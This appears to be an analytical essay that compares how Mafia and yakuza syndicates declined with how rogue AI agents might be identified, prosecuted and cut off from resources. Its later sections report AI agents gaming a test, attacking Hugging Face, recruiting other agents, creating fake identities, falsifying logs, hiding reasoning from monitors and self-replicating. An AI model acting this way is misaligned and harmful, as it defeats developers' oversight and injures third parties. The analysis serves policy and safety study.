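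The explanations seem to apply to different parts of the business. Lotteries and credit cards competed with street gambling and lending, but it took prosecutors and trustees to remove mobsters from unions and break up cartels. Legal competition has not ended the street trade, since most of the recent Mafia cases still involve illegal gambling.

### Comparing American cities

The families outside New York declined much faster than those in it. Hoover's and Finckenauer's figures imply that membership in the New York area fell by more than half, from about 2,000 in 1966 to 880 by 2000. Elsewhere it fell by more than 90%, from about 3,000 to 220.

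Lotteries, credit cards and RICO spread across the whole country, so none of them alone can explain the gap between New York and other cities. The number of agents doesn't explain it either, because New York had the most. The size of the families probably matters more. Where one family had a few dozen members, a single successful case could remove everyone who knew how to run a union or bribe an official. By about 1990 investigators were calling the Los Angeles family the "Mickey Mouse Mafia", and illegal bookmakers there refused to pay it. In New York, five families had hundreds of members between them and a huge construction industry to make money from.

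Local politics may also have played a part. Chicago's Democratic machine outlasted most others, and the city kept one of the stronger families outside New York. That fits Reuter and Tonry's argument, but one city is weak evidence. A better test would be to check whether each family declined soon after its first major convictions. That would require yearly membership counts for every city, but the FBI has published only scattered totals.

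### Explanations for the yakuza's decline

The yakuza's fortunes rose and fell with the Japanese economy. According to Gendai ismedia, one boss from the Kansai region earned hundreds of millions of yen during the boom while still a young man. When the boom ended, the syndicates lost income and fought over the business that remained. Shootings in city centers turned the public against them and built support for a stricter law.

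Rankin (2012), in *21st-Century Yakuza*, dates the turn against the yakuza to the late 1980s and credits stricter laws, tougher policing and a less tolerant public. Tolerance of outlaws had a long history in Japan. Medieval warlords hired bands of seafarers as mercenaries, but hunted them as pirates when their services weren't needed. In a companion article, *Recent Trends in Organized Crime in Japan*, Rankin (2012) writes that "for villains to look bad, the police need to look good", tying the reputation of outlaws to that of the legal system.

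Other explanations for the decline concern the members. Nippon.com's summary of the 2025 figures lists ageing as a cause alongside the exclusion ordinances. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Yakuza Members in Japan Drops Below 20,000 for Record Low*, citing a 2025 report in the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun*, adds that the strict hierarchy puts off young people. *No Way Out*, by the criminologist Noboru Hirosue, reports on his interviews with 11 former yakuza in western Japan from 2014. The reasons for leaving they mentioned most often were the birth of a child, the fear that prison would keep them from seeing that child, and the chance to leave when a boss did. Syndicates had also stopped punishing people for leaving.

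Hirosue thinks the most basic reason members left is that they could no longer support a family once the ordinances were in force. If so, several of these explanations overlap. A man may leave because he has a daughter, but she is a stronger reason when his membership keeps him from opening a bank account.

Martina Baradel, who spent years interviewing yakuza, police and lawyers, treats the syndicates as a kind of private government that regulated local markets for a fee. In her 2026 book, summarized in Nagoya University's *New book examines what happens when Japan’s organized crime dies out*, she argues that legal exclusion, social stigma and tighter market regulation eroded that role. This could explain why the damage to the syndicates lasted, since bar owners who no longer expect the local syndicate to settle disputes have less reason to pay it, even when police aren't watching.

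### What the Japanese figures can show

Japan's yearly police counts can be used to check these explanations against dates. The table's figures come from Gendai ismedia for the years up to 2001, Japan's Ministry of Justice for 2009, and Hirosue for 2016. The later figures come from two Nippon.com summaries of police data, *Life of Crime* for 2020 and *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence* for 2025.

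| End of year | Full members | Associates | Average yearly change in full members since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 68,700 | not given | |
| 1991 | 63,800 | not given | −7% |
| 1992 | 56,600 | not given | −11% |
| 2001 | 43,100 | not given | −3% |
| 2009 | about 38,700 | more than 41,000 | −1% |
| 2016 | 18,100 | not given | −10% |
| 2020 | 13,300 | 12,600 | −7% |
| 2025 | 9,400 | 8,200 | −7% |

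The 2009 figures are calculated from the ministry's report that the three largest syndicates had about 29,800 full members, 77 percent of the total, which gives a total of about 38,700. The ministry's figures show a slow decline over that decade, whereas Gendai ismedia describes a plateau.

Yakuza membership fell fastest around 1992 and after 2009, the periods when Japan introduced its two main sets of rules. The first fall is harder to interpret because it began in 1991, after the boom had ended but before the act took effect. Some members may have quit because they expected the law, and others because the money had run out.

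The end of the boom can't explain the second fall, because the syndicates had already been through almost two decades of a weak economy. *Where Crime Pays Just* (Rankin 2002) described them as surviving the recession by diversifying and downsizing. *Changing Face of the Yakuza* (Hill 2005) described as significant their recent expansion in Tokyo, where they lent money in the entertainment district. But an improving economy may have helped shrink them. Unemployment in Japan fell from about 5 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016, so young men had better alternatives to joining a syndicate.

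Ageing is too slow to explain why the decline sped up from 1 percent a year to 10 percent. A syndicate that stopped recruiting altogether, with members spread evenly over 30-year careers, would lose about a quarter of them in seven years. The yakuza lost more than half of their full members from 2009 to 2016, even though they were still recruiting. Their members' ages were not spread evenly, and men who joined around the peak in 1963 would have been nearing 70 by 2010. That would raise the losses from ageing, but hardly enough to double them.

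Counting only full members would overstate the yakuza's decline in the 2000s. According to the ministry's figures, full membership fell by about 11 percent from 2000 to 2009, while the number of associates rose by about 5 percent. Under the Anti-Boryokudan Act, a man could reduce his legal risk by giving up formal membership and carrying on as before, which probably explains at least some of the fall in membership. From 2009 to 2020, both groups shrank by roughly two-thirds, so members were no longer just becoming associates.

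They could still have left both columns and kept committing crimes, and the table can't show whether they did. It also doesn't measure influence. Newsham (2019), in *Japan's Yakuza*, argues that the syndicates remain powerful in legitimate business and finance. A front company may need only one or two people with yakuza connections, so the syndicates could keep most of that influence even if police counted far fewer members.

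Longer records suggest that some of the decline came before either set of rules. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's yearly total of enforcement against yakuza for ordinary crimes fell from 15,577 in 1965 to 5,267 in 1985, seven years before the Anti-Boryokudan Act took effect, though the 1965 figure includes some traffic deaths and injuries, which exaggerates the fall. The total then stayed between about 3,000 and 4,000 in most of the years published from 1995 to 2016, and dropped to 828 by 2024. The early fall fits Reuter and Tonry's view that the yakuza weakened partly because Japan's central state became more effective. But these totals depend on police effort as well as on the amount of crime.

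### The ordinances as a natural experiment

The economists Tetsuya Hoshino and Takuma Kamada found a way to separate the effect of the exclusion ordinances from that of everything else. Prefectures adopted the ordinances at different times, so for a while some had one and others did not, though all shared the same economy and national laws.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a prefecture with 1,000 yakuza adopts its ordinance early and loses 120 in the following year, while a similar prefecture without an ordinance loses 90. The first prefecture would presumably have lost about 90 anyway, so the estimated effect of the ordinance is 30. This works only if the two prefectures would have had the same losses without the ordinance.

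In *Third-Party Policing Approaches Against Organized Crime* (2021), the economists Hoshino and Kamada used membership figures from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures for 2008 to 2013 and found that the ordinances caused about 20 percent of the recent decline in yakuza membership. Membership fell by about 30 percent during the study, so out of every 1,000 yakuza about 300 left, about 60 of them because of the ordinances. In a related 2020 paper, they put the share at 26 percent.

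The campaign probably caused more than a fifth of the decline, because the method credits an ordinance only with changes that differ between early and late prefectures. The other 240 departures include the effects of anything that affected every prefecture at once. Ageing and the economy did, but so did much of the campaign itself, such as the 2007 guidelines, police pressure across the country and the clauses that banks added to their contracts. A mid-level boss quoted by the Japan Subculture Research Center had lost his bank account and his apartment and said that "getting out of the yakuza is sounding better all the time". A bank with branches nationwide could have closed his account whether or not his prefecture had an ordinance.

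The estimate has other weaknesses. The study stops in 2013, so it misses any slower effects. The prefectures did not choose their dates at random. Fukuoka went first because of its violent syndicates, and membership there might have changed anyway. The police figures were yearly, so the economists had to estimate the months in between, which makes it harder to distinguish a prefecture that adopted the rule in April from one that adopted it in August. Still, this is the only direct estimate here of what a single measure achieved, and the effect is large for a local rule that rarely sends anyone to prison.

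The effect was stronger where one syndicate dominated. Hoshino and Kamada measured this with an index that adds up the squared share of each syndicate in a prefecture and subtracts the total from one:

index = 1 − Σ s²

A prefecture with a single syndicate scores 0, and one split evenly between two scores 0.5. The paper calls a high score "concentrated", which is confusing because the yakuza in a high-scoring prefecture belong to many rival groups. Its explanation is that a syndicate surrounded by rivals works harder to keep its members, whereas one without rivals has less need to.

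*Enforcement against Organized Crime Fosters Illegal Markets* (Hoshino and Kamada 2020) applies the same approach to fraud. The average loss in an organized fraud case rose from 2.7 million yen in 2011 to 5 million in 2013, and the paper attributes nearly 40 percent of a recent increase in the average loss to the ordinances. In Tokyo, arrests of yakuza for fraud rose after the ordinance, while their arrests for other crimes did not. This is better evidence of displacement than the national trends, but it is less secure than the result for membership, because the paper measures the loss per case rather than the total, and a caller can defraud someone in a prefecture with different rules. If the result is right, the campaign caused part of the decline in yakuza and part of the growth in a crime that replaced their old income.

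### Comparing syndicates

Japan's largest syndicates shrank at almost the same rate between 2020 and 2025.

| Syndicate | Full members, 2020 | Full members, 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yamaguchi-gumi | 3,800 | 3,100 | −18% |
| Sumiyoshi-kai | 2,600 | 2,100 | −19% |
| Inagawa-kai | 2,000 | 1,600 | −20% |
| Kobe Yamaguchi-gumi | 1,200 | 110 | −91% |
| Kizuna-kai | 230 | 50 | −78% |

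The similar declines of the top three syndicates suggest shared causes, such as the ordinances and ageing, rather than the skill of particular bosses. The Kobe Yamaguchi-gumi is an exception. It broke away from the Yamaguchi-gumi in 2015, and their feud had produced 82 incidents and 259 arrests by the end of 2020. The Kizuna-kai later broke away from the Kobe group. Both breakaway groups almost disappeared, while the Yamaguchi-gumi shrank no faster than the other large syndicates, even though all of them faced the same national law and exclusion clauses.

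The feud and the splits probably did more damage to the breakaway groups than the police did. Some of the Kobe group's members may have gone to other syndicates, so its collapse may not have removed all 1,090 of them from the yakuza. But the collapse suggests that a syndicate already under legal pressure can fall apart quickly once its members doubt it will survive.

Pressure on one group can also help its rivals. *Blessing or Curse for Organized Crime?* (Kamada, 2026) studies Japan's switch from domestic coal to imported oil in the 1960s. Some yakuza groups had made money from the mines by supplying labor or breaking strikes. When the mines closed, these groups weakened and arrests of their members fell. But arrests of other yakuza in the coal regions rose, and conflicts over territory increased for decades as outside groups moved in. Prefectures that lost more mining jobs still had more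 yakuza prisoners per capita between 2006 and 2019.

The ordinances partly broke this pattern because they applied to every syndicate, leaving no rival free to take over. After a prefecture adopted one, the link between lost mining jobs and imprisoned yakuza weakened by about half for ordinary members but did not change for senior members. Kamada attributes this to senior members being more committed and having more to lose by leaving. Prison numbers are an indirect measure of how many yakuza an area has, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that exclusion reduced membership, and they suggest that it worked mainly on the lower ranks. Kamada notes that nobody has measured the relative effects of the 1992 act and the ordinances.

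### Italy

Italy helps test explanations that depend on American or Japanese conditions. Sicily's mafia did not have to recruit from a shrinking immigrant neighborhood, and it did not lose the profits of an asset boom. In 1992 it murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, two judges who led the fight against it. Reuter and Tonry report that parliament then passed unusually severe laws, courts imprisoned generations of leaders, and hundreds of mafiosi changed sides. The state confiscated assets on a large scale and dissolved hundreds of local governments under mafia influence. They report that killings by the mafias fell sharply and the Sicilian mafia lost much of its power.

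Italy weakened the Sicilian mafia without the social changes that helped in the United States, so a determined campaign can weaken a mafia by itself. But the Sicilian mafia is still powerful and active at home, whereas the American families have vanished from some cities. This difference is roughly what we would expect if prosecution did much of the damage in both countries and social change then kept the American families from recovering. Italy did have one social change of its own that helped the state, as the murders led citizens to form many local antimafia associations.

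The 'Ndrangheta of Calabria is harder to judge. Reuter and Tonry include it among the mafias in sharp decline, but Italian investigators generally regard it as the country's most powerful mafia, even though it faces the same laws as the others. It relies heavily on blood relatives, who are less likely to testify against each other.

### What the campaigns depended on

Only a few countries have greatly weakened a mafia, and their campaigns had many features in common, so the evidence can't show exactly how much each feature mattered. The evidence is stronger for some features than for others.

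Campaigns like these seem to require a state that is stronger than the criminals and mostly not in their pay. Mexico's ruling party had an arrangement with drug traffickers that broke down when the party lost its monopoly on power, and the state has seemed unable to control the violent gangs that followed. Hoshino and Kamada cite studies from Latin America in which removing gang leaders and sending in troops increased violence. The United States had plenty of corrupt local police, but the FBI and federal prosecutors could work around them. A state can therefore have some corruption as long as a capable part of it is beyond the criminals' influence.

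A long effort also seems necessary. Jacobs and Gouldin concluded that a short campaign could not succeed and urged governments to act quickly when new syndicates appear. Japan's mass arrests of the 1960s had no lasting effect, and its exclusion ordinances came 18 years after the Anti-Boryokudan Act. The American families replaced their bosses repeatedly before running short of capable successors.

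The groups' dependence on lawful business gave both governments their best opportunity to weaken them. Mafia families needed unions and contractors, and yakuza needed landlords, banks and construction firms. In Fukuoka, police publicly named nine construction companies whose managers had played golf with yakuza leaders. The local government barred the companies from public works, and two went bankrupt. Police nationwide found only 62 to 71 people or companies a year breaking the ordinances at the time, but a few such examples were enough for firms that relied on public contracts. This method works much less well against a group that sells drugs to willing customers for cash.

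Both campaigns were easier because the groups were stable, with names and known members. Japan can't designate a syndicate without these features. RICO can be used against looser groups, but the FBI still relied on charts of ranks that changed slowly. The journalist Jake Adelstein told the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's podcast *The Last Yakuza* that the yakuza were easy to study because they were "so darn organized". Fan magazines sent photographers to their monthly meetings.

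Slow recruitment based on trust helped the campaigns because a group could not quickly replace the members it lost. But the same trust kept members silent for decades, and in the 'Ndrangheta it apparently still does. Slow recruitment weakens a group only once investigators have found a way to make members talk or to record them.

Fear of prison gave some members a reason to break with their groups. Gravano testified against Gotti to avoid spending his life in prison, and Hirosue's interviewees feared being separated from their children. Many bosses died in prison without cooperating, but the fear did not have to work on everyone, because one underboss's testimony could convict a boss.

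Public support helped everywhere and was probably essential to Japan's approach, which relied on ordinary businesses to turn yakuza away. Reuter and Tonry describe legitimate entrepreneurs in Italy as a major obstacle, because some want the mafia's services, such as collecting debts faster and more cheaply than the courts can. In Japan, a bar owner who used to call the local yakuza about a violent customer needed to believe that the police would come instead.

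## Identifying and prosecuting: what would carry over to rogue AI

So far, AI agents have gone rogue mostly while developers or evaluators were training or testing them. The agents were usually working on a task people had given them, but used means nobody had allowed.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a program and bring back hidden text as proof. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store.

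About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

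The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They believed a scorer would read their logs and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the logs this way, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

Later that month the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior on a smaller scale. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world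 harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the rate of 10 in 122 is weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

In both cases the agents ran on computers that OpenAI or AISI controlled, so the people responsible could stop them once they noticed. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

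*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents from 2026, including these. It uses words such as "believed" only for what an agent wrote in its reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. It is sensible to read any account of these incidents this way, because we can describe what an agent wrote and did without settling whether it has a mind.

Neither METR nor Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the agents with the Mafia or the yakuza. Any such comparison is an inference from their findings, and one large incident is weak evidence for it.

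### Which agent did it?

A prosecution needs a defendant who remains the same person from the crime to the trial. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so it may be unclear how many took part in an event. They use "thin" identification to mean tying an agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification means telling the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with their own goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one.

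The Hugging Face attack shows why the second problem is hard. The agent that started the message board named itself after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent over its notes. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of agents. A court could treat the two as separate offenders or as one offender continuing under a new name, and no existing rule settles which is right. The FBI did not face this question when the Genovese family hid its real boss behind Anthony Salerno, because they were two different men.

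Tying the agents to a company was easier. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI made the connection on July 20, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Models and the companies that train them last much longer than any single agent, so investigators could treat them somewhat as the FBI treated Mafia families, and keep files on which company trained a model, who runs it and through which account. This would work poorly for a model that anyone can download, because thousands of unrelated people could be running it.

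Japan could not designate agents like these because they form no lasting group. Tokuryu are a closer human parallel, but even a tokuryu organizer is one person whom police can eventually arrest.

### Ranks, leaders and recruits

The agents did form a hierarchy. The newcomer with the larger budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of their work further down. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents specialized, and the group developed signals for claiming a task or stopping another agent's.

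All of this developed in only a few days, whereas a Mafia soldier might answer to the same captain for decades. By the time investigators had charted the message board as the FBI charted the families, every agent on it would probably have stopped running.

Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after the attack's leaders stopped, but losing them may not be why. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, and so many ordinary agents stopped with them that the drop may have had little to do with the coordinators. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, which could also explain the drop. A better test would be to stop only the coordinators of a similar group in a sealed environment and see how quickly others took over.

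The earlier handover suggests that other agents could take over quickly. Mafia bosses who replaced convicted ones often lacked their predecessors' contacts and experience, but an agent that takes over from a copy of the same model starts with the same abilities and can read the notes. Good successors would therefore usually be available, although a very large budget or unusual access to computers might still make some agents hard to replace.

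Recruitment was much faster than in the Mafia, where a recruit had to serve an apprenticeship before anyone fully trusted him. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that the attack quickly drew in more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. The agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but also that it would help the others. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic to follow, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks already had much in common.

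Such quick trust could also help investigators. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone had been undercover for six years when he was about to become a Mafia member. The message board had no initiation, so an investigator's AI agent could probably have joined within minutes. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, one hesitant agent went ahead after another posted that authorization had arrived. A false message from an investigator might have stopped agents just as easily, at least until they learned to check who was writing.

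OpenAI replaced its software store on July 6 after a group of agents overloaded it, which also erased the messages that group had left there. By July 8, newly launched agents had begun leaving messages there again. No agent from the old group had to survive or recruit them, because the new agents ran on the same kind of model, faced the same pressure and found the same way to leave messages. Arresting every member of a Mafia family at once would have come much closer to ending the family.

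### When the evidence is better than a wiretap

Investigators got evidence from the AI agents that the FBI could rarely have hoped for in Mafia cases. The New York task force had to persuade a frightened garbage hauler to wear a recorder before it could get a microphone into a boss's car. METR received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices.

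The transcripts also contain something close to evidence of intent. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that criminologists usually hear an offender's excuses only after the crime, whereas an agent's reasoning comes before the act. Some agents wrote that an action was probably unauthorized and then did it anyway, and similar notes from a Mafia boss would have made him much easier to convict.

But this evidence can fail in several ways, and most of them have already happened.

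| What goes wrong | What happened in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents falsify the logs | About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all small in scale | METR |
| Someone erases the messages | Replacing the software store wiped the earlier message board | METR |
| Few people are watching | A monitor covering 20 percent of samples took six weeks to catch an OpenAI model that was telling itself to hide mistakes | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
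| The reasoning misleads | Anthropic first put three incidents down mainly to a faulty test setup, partly because its models had written that they were in a simulation, and later judged that reasoning biased | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| The company controls access | OpenAI could redact METR's report and limited how much raw reasoning it quoted | METR |

METR said that its report disclosed any redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. It also could not rule out that it had missed more skillful falsification.

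The amount of material is also a problem. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its investigators to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the test. METR found no sign that the model was covering for other agents and thought its mistakes came mostly from the complexity of the material, but investigators would do better to also use a model from another developer.

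Developers may be able to keep a model's written reasoning useful as evidence by not training the model on it. The agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but not the record of their reasoning. METR thinks this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training penalized a model for writing down bad intentions. The model learned to hide them and kept misbehaving.

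Developers can therefore lose the advantage of readable reasoning by punishing models for what it reveals. They would also lose it if future models stopped reasoning in ordinary language, or if agents moved to computers where nobody kept logs. An agent running on a stolen or secretly rented machine might leave investigators with less evidence than the New York task force had on Anthony Corallo before it bugged his driver's car.

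Messages between agents might remain useful as evidence for longer. Mafia members who feared microphones could not easily run their businesses in silence, and 700 agents could not have coordinated an attack without writing to each other. But researchers have shown that models can hide messages inside innocent-looking text, so investigators could lose this source too.

### Punishment and witnesses

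Mafia prosecutors relied on members' fear of prison, and researchers disagree about whether anything similar could work on AI agents.

Arbel and colleagues think the law could deter AI agents. They argue that a capable agent will avoid harmful conduct if the legal response would set back its goals, even if it has no feelings. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that classical deterrence, in which an offender expects a penalty and holds back, "has no referent" in the incidents they studied. These positions are compatible because Arbel and colleagues describe what would happen under laws that do not yet exist.

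The Hugging Face attack hints at how AI agents might respond to the prospect of a penalty. The agents in that attack expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, which mattered to their goal. They cheated anyway, and many searched for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. An agent that believed detection was certain might have behaved differently.

Many agents also had little to lose. METR found coordinators that assigned other agents to be recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. One recruiter argued that an agent that had already spoiled its chances would lose nothing by helping hundreds of others. Japanese police say that tokuryu organizers treat juveniles as disposable, but a sentence can still damage a juvenile's future. A court could take much less from an agent that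 will stop running in a few days anyway.

Developers can retrain a model or change the conditions it works under. A new version of a model changes every agent that runs on it, which no prison program could do for every member of a syndicate at once. When Anthropic recreated its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Adding signs that an attack was unauthorized also made an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, much less likely to carry it out. These are the company's own results, reported by Lemieux and Abouzeid, and 30 percent is still very high.

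Testimony would also work differently. Salvatore Gravano could describe his years at John Gotti's side, but an agent may lose its memory of an event once it stops running, unless the logs survive. Investigators can instead put the same model back in the same situation many times and see what it does, which they could not do with Gravano. They can also question the model, though the setting of the interview can affect its answers, as it does with human witnesses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

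Investigators can question a model only while it is available. METR could not question the internal model that did most of the work in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't". But OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Developers could train agents to report such things to a person as well as refuse. Unlike a human informer, an agent would need no reduced sentence or new identity, though developers would have to check that it was not inventing reports to earn approval. Refusals can also spread from one agent to another. In an Anthropic experiment, after one agent declined part of its work, others that shared its notebook declined too, but the staff did not notice for three days.

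### What criminologists make of it

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argued that criminologists should study AI agents as actors that interact with one another, not only as tools for human offenders. The article distinguishes conduct that departs from expectations, conduct that breaks a rule, and crime. Campedelli also asks whether theories about human offenders will be enough, since machines may not simply imitate people.

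Lemieux and Abouzeid examined that question by comparing the incidents of 2026 with 11 families of criminological theory. The theories that fit best explain crime by opportunity and control. In routine activity theory, for example, crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody capable is guarding it. The theory explains little about why the offender is willing, so it does not require the offender to have feelings.

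Later versions of the theory add two roles, a "handler" who restrains the offender and a "place manager" who runs the setting. In the Hugging Face case, all the controls failed together. OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, its software store let them reach the internet, and Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but did not alert the staff on call. OpenAI later reported that this kind of misbehavior was about a hundred times rarer under the safeguards it uses for its products.

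Theories that depend on human emotion or attachment fared badly. One holds that people obey rules partly because of their bonds to family, school and work, but agents have almost nothing like these. Another attributes crime to poor self-control, but single agents in Anthropic's incidents persisted for 10 to 34 hours, which is the opposite of impulsive.

The study cannot show that weak controls caused the incidents, because it covers only cases that someone noticed and disclosed and has no comparison group of agents that faced the same opportunities and behaved well. Both limits are stated in the paper. But its conclusion fits what happened to the yakuza, who lost members fastest when banks, landlords and golf courses began turning them away. It also suggests that the most transferable parts of the two campaigns are those that targeted the people around the offender.

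### Whom the law can reach

Courts can punish only those the law recognizes as offenders. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that an AI agent lacks legal personhood, the legal capacity to act and a guilty mind. The article describes agents that hire people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. These people may not be guilty either if they do not know what they are helping with, and the user may never have asked for a crime. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap.

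A British case comes close to this. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him at a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime but did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

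Prosecutors could not charge an AI agent under RICO, because a defendant must be able to hold an interest in property, which an AI agent currently cannot do. They could charge a person who used agents to commit fraud, and the agents' messages would be excellent evidence. But if no human intended the crime, there would probably be nobody to convict of the predicate offences, the underlying crimes that a RICO charge requires.

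*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) observes that AI agents are becoming subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or break it. Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI refer to model behavior that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but they place the duties on developers. California's act requires developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Lemieux and Abouzeid read the act's definitions as so narrow that nearly all the incidents they studied would fall outside them.

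California therefore turned to older laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, its operating company and 100 defendants not yet identified, none of which is an AI model. The state says that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the law on unfair competition. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

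The complaint directly challenges the idea of a responsibility gap, which Krook says arises when a developer could not have predicted what its agent would do. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew that its models could be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The 80 incidents may be the state's best argument, since it is hard to call something unforeseeable after it has happened dozens of times, but much depends on how many came before July and how serious they were.

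The closest precedents for this suit seem to be the civil RICO cases against unions and Japan's rule that bosses must pay for damage by their followers, even without proof that they ordered it. A similar rule for developers would spare victims from having to prove what the company knew, which is the hardest part of a case. It would also make developers pay for accidents they had taken reasonable steps to prevent. Krook proposes strict liability for developers, meaning liability without proof of fault, but limits it to public harms and risks to society as a whole.

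However, the government could prove a Mafia case with its own recordings, whereas OpenAI holds most of the record of what its agents did. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. METR has called for independent investigations that would also examine whether training caused the behavior, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full one to take weeks or months. METR got its access because OpenAI invited it in, but unless the law requires such access, a company that fears being sued has a reason not to invite anyone.

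Arbel and colleagues propose making AI agents themselves answerable by having them run special corporations that humans own. A digital certificate would show which corporation had taken an action. Victims could sue the corporation, so its agents would have reason to obey the law to protect its money. This might work well for agents that trade and sign contracts, since a contract without the certificate would have no legal force. It would do less against theft or hacking, because neither requires a valid contract.

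Current law depends on finding the human in charge. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of the software project Matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, so the maintainer still had no identifiable person to sue.

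## Cutting rogue AI off from computing power, money and accounts

A yakuza member can still eat, sleep and meet his friends when every bank and landlord turns him away, but an AI agent can't do anything without a computer to run on. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen model that nobody is running to DNA in a test tube. Exclusion could therefore limit rogue AI much more than it limited the yakuza, if suppliers could tell which customers to refuse.

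Agents that had left their developer's computers would first need computing power, along with money to pay for it and accounts with banks, cloud companies or payment services. They might also need people for tasks that require a body or a legal identity. Each of these has a supplier who could refuse.

### How much refusal would be enough

Suppliers would not have to refuse every time. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model of animal populations to groups of AI agents that try to add more agents to their number. The size of the group, N, changes according to

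τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

Here τ is the length of one round of attempts and p is the chance that the round succeeds. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost in the same round. Agents drop out when they use up their budgets, lose access to a computer, or get detected and shut down. On average, the group grows only if p is greater than μ/κ.

Suppose a success adds two agents for each existing one and the group loses 10 percent of its agents per round. The group then needs a success rate above 5 percent to grow. If suppliers cancelled accounts faster and the group lost 30 percent per round, it would need a success rate above 15 percent. Better checks on new customers would also lower the success rate.

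Cooperation helps the agents because a larger group can share more discoveries and may succeed more often. In an invented example, 100 agents have a 4 percent chance of success and 10,000 have a 12 percent chance.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per round if 10% are lost | Average change per round if 30% are lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4% | −2% | −22% |
| 10,000 | 12% | +14% | −6% |

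With weak exclusion, the small group shrinks and the large one grows, even though the agents in both are equally capable. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents cannot show that a large group would be safe. Stronger exclusion shrinks both groups, but an even larger group might still get past 15 percent, so exclusion works best if it starts early.

The paper presents this as a toy theory, not a forecast. It assumes a group loses the same share of its agents whatever its size, though a large group is probably easier to notice. It also assumes there are always enough computers to take over. Both assumptions probably make growth look easier than it would be.

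### Computing power

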